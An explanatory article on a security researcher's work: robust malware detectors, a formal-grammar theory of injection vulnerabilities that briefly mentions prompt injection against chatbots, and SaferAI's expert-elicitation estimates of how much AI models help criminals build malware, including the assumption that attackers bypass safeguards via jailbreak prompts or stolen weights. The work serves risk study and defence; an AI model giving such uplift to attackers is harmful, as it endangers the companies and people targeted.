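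| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

Feature selection with a random forest beat ERDALT on both measures and is much simpler. Some of the gap in AUC probably comes from the choice of model, since random forests did better than neural networks on these features even without a defence. ERDALT still improves the neural network, and both of its parts matter. Robustness was 91.0% with the learned first layer alone. With monotonicity alone it was 71.5%, lower than with neither part.

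An attacker who has the source code can remove parts of a program as well as add them, which breaks the assumption behind the 40 features. Attackers can also hide part of a program's content from static analysis. Analysts can instead use dynamic analysis, running the program in a sealed environment and recording what it does, though some malware checks for such an environment and avoids malicious behaviour there. CentraleSupélec lists two papers by Raulin, Gimenez, Han and Viet Triem Tong in this area. The 2022 paper is about representing records of malware execution in a form that both experts and machine learning can use. The 2023 paper presents BAGUETTE, which searches dynamic analysis reports for evidence of malicious behaviour.

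### How injection attacks work

With Eric Alata of LAAS-CNRS, Gimenez has also looked for guarantees against injection attacks, in which a system reads a user's input as part of a command. Alata and Gimenez gave a talk on the subject in 2023, *A theory of injection-based vulnerabilities in formal grammars*, and published an article of the same name in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2025. The talk introduced the problem with a fill-in-the-blanks question, "Paris is to … what London is to …". Most people answer "France" and "England". But someone could put "o crowded for you, and that's" in the first blank and "me" in the second, which gives "Paris is too crowded for you, and that's what London is to me."

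Software often builds commands by inserting a user's text into a developer's template. If the text changes the structure of the command, a database or browser may do something the developer never intended. In their 2025 workshop paper, *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, Alata and Gimenez argue that the many existing defences are generally ad hoc and treat the symptoms. They wanted to know why nearly every language seems vulnerable to injection.

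Their theory uses formal grammars, sets of rules that generate all the valid commands in a language. They assume that the developer has an intent for each blank in a command template, such as a name, a number or a condition, and that this intent corresponds to a symbol or sequence of symbols in the grammar. A template is "intent-equivalent" if the intent can appear in the blank and the inputs that make the completed command valid are exactly those that the grammar can generate from the intent. Any other input then produces a syntax error instead of a working command.

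In a toy language, for example, the valid strings are some number of a's, then cd, then the same number of b's. In the template aa_cdbbb, only a single a as input gives a valid string. If the developer expected that input, the template is safe.

Alata and Gimenez studied when a computer can check this for any template. A computer can always do so for regular grammars, the simplest class they considered. For context-free grammars, which allow nested structures such as brackets within brackets, it can do so if the intent consists of basic tokens like a string or a number. For more complicated intents, no program can give the right answer in every case. In practice, most blanks expect basic tokens, so tools could check many real templates before anyone uses the software.

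### Languages without injection

A stronger property, intent-security, requires every possible template in a language to be safe. Results on this property are mostly negative. No language that contains an infinite regular language can have it, because an infinite regular language must have some part that can repeat. For example, if a command can contain a list, a user who is asked for one item can enter "milk, eggs" and get two. Lists and chains of conditions are common in programming languages, which largely explains why so many are vulnerable to injection.

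No infinite context-free language is secure when a template has two blanks. In the template `aa_cd_bb`, the developer may expect `a` in the first blank and `b` in the second, but `aa` and `bb` also work because the number of `a`s still matches the number of `b`s. Either blank would be safe if the other were already filled in. These attacks need blanks on both sides of a nested structure, and Alata and Gimenez say they are rare in practice.

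With a single blank, some infinite languages are secure, including the toy language, but there is no general procedure for determining whether a given grammar is secure. Alata and Gimenez advise language designers to avoid repeating patterns where user input may appear and to be careful with nested structures that can have blanks on both sides. The 2025 workshop paper develops design patterns for grammars that are secure from the start.

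Alata and Gimenez also showed how to make any context-free language secure for up to k blanks, with basic tokens as intents, by writing each command k + 1 times. At least one copy then has no blank, and its structure determines the structure of all the others. The new language is no longer context-free, and the method is impractical, since protecting two blanks would mean writing every database query three times. They present it only as a proof of concept.

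The theory covers syntax, so it can't catch well-formed input with a harmful meaning, such as another person's account number. It also depends on the software following its official grammar, and OWASP's *Injection Theory*, a guide from a web security organisation, warns that real parsers have corner cases and flaws that may not match it. Filters that clean up user input before it reaches the template need separate analysis, which Alata and Gimenez left for future work. Their talk also mentioned prompt injection against chatbots, but the results don't carry over directly because ordinary English has no official grammar to check a template against.

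Existing languages such as SQL, the standard language for database queries, will stay in use even though a safer design is possible, so attacks on them still have to be detected. In 2024, Quetel, Alata, Gimenez and two colleagues published a data collector for intrusion detection that works inside the parser, where the structure of a command is visible. Gimenez also worked on Superviz25-SQL, a dataset for developing and testing SQL injection detectors.

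## Work with SaferAI on estimating cyber risk from AI

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which is based in France. The organisation rates how well the leading AI companies manage risk, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website.

Gimenez and four others wrote SaferAI's pilot study on AI and cybercrime, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025. For the study, security specialists estimated how much an AI model would help criminals create malware. Gimenez was also one of the nine named participants in the workshop that produced the estimates. In December, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to nine kinds of attack. Gimenez isn't an author of that report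 but is thanked in it among the advisers and reviewers, with a note that such help doesn't imply endorsement.

Neither Gimenez nor SaferAI seems to have publicly explained how they came to work together. Yufei Han of Inria also took part in the workshop. Mario Fritz, a co-author of the paper on robust malware detectors, co-wrote the December report, but neither connection shows who contacted whom.

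### From a test score to a risk

Regulators would rather know how much harm an AI model will do than how it scores on a benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of aviation, where US rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can't enforce a similar limit for AI without an estimate of the risk.

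SaferAI wants to estimate uplift, the change in an attacker's chance of success, number of attacks or damage done that comes from using AI. Because there is little data on crimes committed with AI, the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from specialists. The nuclear industry has long used it for the same reason.

A risk model makes the specialists' job easier by splitting a harmful event into parts that they can estimate separately. In the pilot's scenario, a cybercrime group sends tailored fake messages to staff at a very large US company, gets into its systems and installs malware. The group then spreads through the network and steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts. In the table, only the 25% figure comes from the study, and the other values are invented to show how the parts combine.

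| Part of the scenario | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the attack | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 |
| Chance that the fake messages get the group in | 20% |
| Chance that it then develops and deploys malware successfully | 25% |
| Chance that it then achieves its aims | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million |

Multiplying the values gives 20 successful attacks and $100 million of damage a year. If AI doubled any one of the six values and the others stayed the same, the damage would double.

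The pilot covered only the malware step. Murray and colleagues chose this step because writing malware is close to ordinary programming, for which several benchmarks exist. They told the experts to assume that the group could use the model's full abilities, either through prompts that get around its safeguards or by having its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The estimates therefore don't account for any protection from the safeguards.

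### The workshop

The researchers described a model's abilities using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions. Each puzzle has a first solve time (FST), the time the fastest human team took to solve it. FST is also a good guide to difficulty for AI, since a model that solves a puzzle with a high FST usually solves those with lower FSTs too. A single puzzle can therefore represent a level of ability.

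The team picked five puzzles that involved attack more than defence, had some connection to malware and ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimate the group's chance of creating the malware with that model's help. They also received a baseline of 25%, the chance without AI that professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

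The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers divided the experts into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half reading a description and writing down a first estimate with a short reason, five looking at one another's figures and discussing them, and two and a half giving a final estimate. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree at the end. It seems to have worked at least once, when one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle went from 75% to 30%. Everyone else's first estimate had been between 25% and 35%.

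### Two groups, two answers

The paper's appendix contains the individual estimates, without names. These are the averages of the final ones:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | FST | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 41.5% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
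| Frog WAF | 330 min | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

The leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve puzzles with an FST of up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the estimates and concluded that these models raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A straight line between the first two averages gives 33% at 32 minutes, so this result doesn't depend much on the choice of curve.

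For a model that solves all of Cybench, they report 40–65%. This extrapolates somewhat beyond the data, because four Cybench puzzles, including one that took the fastest team 24 hours, have a higher FST than the hardest one the experts saw.

The fourth puzzle is a case where the overall average means little. To solve it, a player has to break out of a restricted environment by abusing the format that the programming language Python uses to store objects. The five final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in group A and 33% and 33% in group B. Their average is 48.2%, but no expert's final estimate was between 33% and 55%. In the invented example above, group A's average would raise the yearly damage from $100 million to $233 million, and group B's to $132 million.

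Discussion widened this gap from about 18 points, with averages of 51.7% and 33.5%, to 25 points. Most of the change came from one member of group A, who went from 40% to 55%. The groups talked separately, so neither had to answer the other's arguments.

Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought the harder puzzles came close to the complications of real malware development. One wrote that the fourth puzzle was more realistic than the earlier ones because it had many real-world constraints.

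Group B thought that solving competition puzzles was weak evidence of being able to develop real malware, because each puzzle is an isolated problem while malware development involves many connected ones. They added that few people know how to use a language model well inside a larger system. One member, who admitted they could not solve the fourth puzzle in four hours, still gave it only 33%, because "building LLM tools is still hard". After a discussion, the same expert decided to focus less on whether a puzzle was hard and more on whether it resembled a real network.

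This disagreement is probably the most useful result of the pilot. The experts had the same information about the hypothetical model but differed over what it meant for a real attack. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this. They would prefer uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI on tasks close to the real one.

### How far to trust the numbers

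The sample was very small. SaferAI invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and nine attended. Two had to leave after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The appendix lists seven experts, two of whom have no estimates from the third puzzle onwards, which fits this account if both excluded experts had answered every question. The averages for the three hardest puzzles are therefore based on five people, three from group A and two from group B.

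Because the estimates are anonymous, nobody can tell from the paper which were Gimenez's, or whether Gimenez was one of the five.

Some participants also reported an upward bias, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty and they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. This bias can't explain everything, since two of the five lowered their estimates between the second and third puzzles, even though the FST had nearly tripled. One explained that the third puzzle looked more tedious than creative. This is a known weakness of FST, as a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious or requires obscure knowledge, without being a good test of general ability. Giving each expert the puzzles in a different order would have been a simple check on the bias.

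The experts also kept asking about things the scenario left open, such as how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. People who agreed about AI would still give different estimates if they made different assumptions about these details.

### What changed in the December report

The larger report has nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each includes estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The chance of success is broken down by steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and a Bayesian network connects the parts. For some of the estimates, the researchers replaced Cybench with BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

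Murray and colleagues recruited nine human experts for one scenario, ransomware against a small business. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each. Asking humans about every scenario would have taken a very long time, so for the others they used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as one of five invented security professionals.

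They combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part of the scenario from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. After many repetitions, the figures form a distribution that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated damage went up in seven of the nine scenarios. It went down for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, which seems odd, since a skilled attacker could simply not use an unhelpful tool. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI would get in the way of such attackers. The rest has to do with the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the report uses a distribution whose mean is

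(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the baseline estimate for damage runs from $1 million to $15 million, with $2 million most likely, the mean is $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps $2 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million, and AI appears to have halved the damage. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this, so these two results reflect how they made their estimates more than how AI affects espionage or ransomware.

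For the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as theirs. However, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions earlier research in which simulated experts' ratings of scenarios had a positive bias and matched human ratings only moderately well. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

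### Models have outgrown Cybench

One criterion for choosing benchmarks in the December report was that current models should still have room to improve. Cybench met it at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had solved about 20% of its puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached around 60% later that year.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it tried, in all ten attempts at each. The company left out the other five puzzles because of infrastructure constraints. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes Mythos as the first model to complete every task in Cybench. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the best models.

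At the time of the pilot, a model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos did so about a year later. Taken literally, the pilot's curve implies that a criminal group with full access to Mythos would have a 40–65% chance of creating its malware, but Anthropic limited the model's release, so most criminals didn't have that access. The curve also can't distinguish Mythos from stronger models, since scores stop at 100%.

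In a newer test, outside testers had Mythos attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, which required a chain of connected steps and would have taken an expert more than ten hours by their estimate. Mythos was the first frontier model to succeed. Group B's members had doubted that skill at isolated puzzles would carry over to this kind of work, so the result favours group A. It isn't conclusive, because the simulated networks lacked active defences and Mythos failed a different test involving industrial control systems.

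### Would it be better to ask directly?

In 2026, a critic put a more basic objection to SaferAI, asking why it didn't show experts the AI model, tell them everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect each year. The critic thought that benchmark scores were a poor guide to the likely impact of a model like Mythos. The critic also thought that multiplying separate estimates leaves out some of the things that matter most, such as more criminals attempting attacks as they become more profitable, and companies spending more on defence if they lose too much money.

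Such reactions can easily outweigh the original effect. In the invented example, raising the malware step from 25% to 48.2% brings the yearly damage to $193 million. If the profits also attract 50% more groups, the damage rises to $289 million. If companies instead respond by halving the chance that an intruder gets in, it falls to $96 million, less than before AI. An expert who answers the broad question can take these reactions into account, at least roughly.

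SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on elicitation supports breaking a problem into parts. Defenders also can't use a single figure for total damage to decide which step of an attack to work on. People who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently.

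The pilot only partly supports that last point, since its experts interpreted even a narrow question in different ways. The critic also had a good answer to the idea that agreement is easier on narrow questions, which was that experts who agree about every part but not the total disagree about how the parts fit together, and a fixed formula hides this.

SaferAI acknowledges that the advantage of asking narrow questions may be lost when the answers are multiplied together, and that treating the parts as independent is a limitation. Modelling the connections would mean asking experts for more numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which has several SaferAI co-authors but not Gimenez, notes that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. It describes the assumption of independence as common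 and rarely justified.

The direct approach is feasible. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, researchers asked experts about the total damage from worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. When the experts assumed that AI able to create such worms was widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. That study also had a small sample and very uncertain estimates, so asking directly doesn't remove the main difficulty. SaferAI would like to use both methods and check the detailed models against the broad answers, but it hasn't had the time, or the money to pay enough experts. The human study of the small-business scenario alone took eight weeks and cost $10,000.
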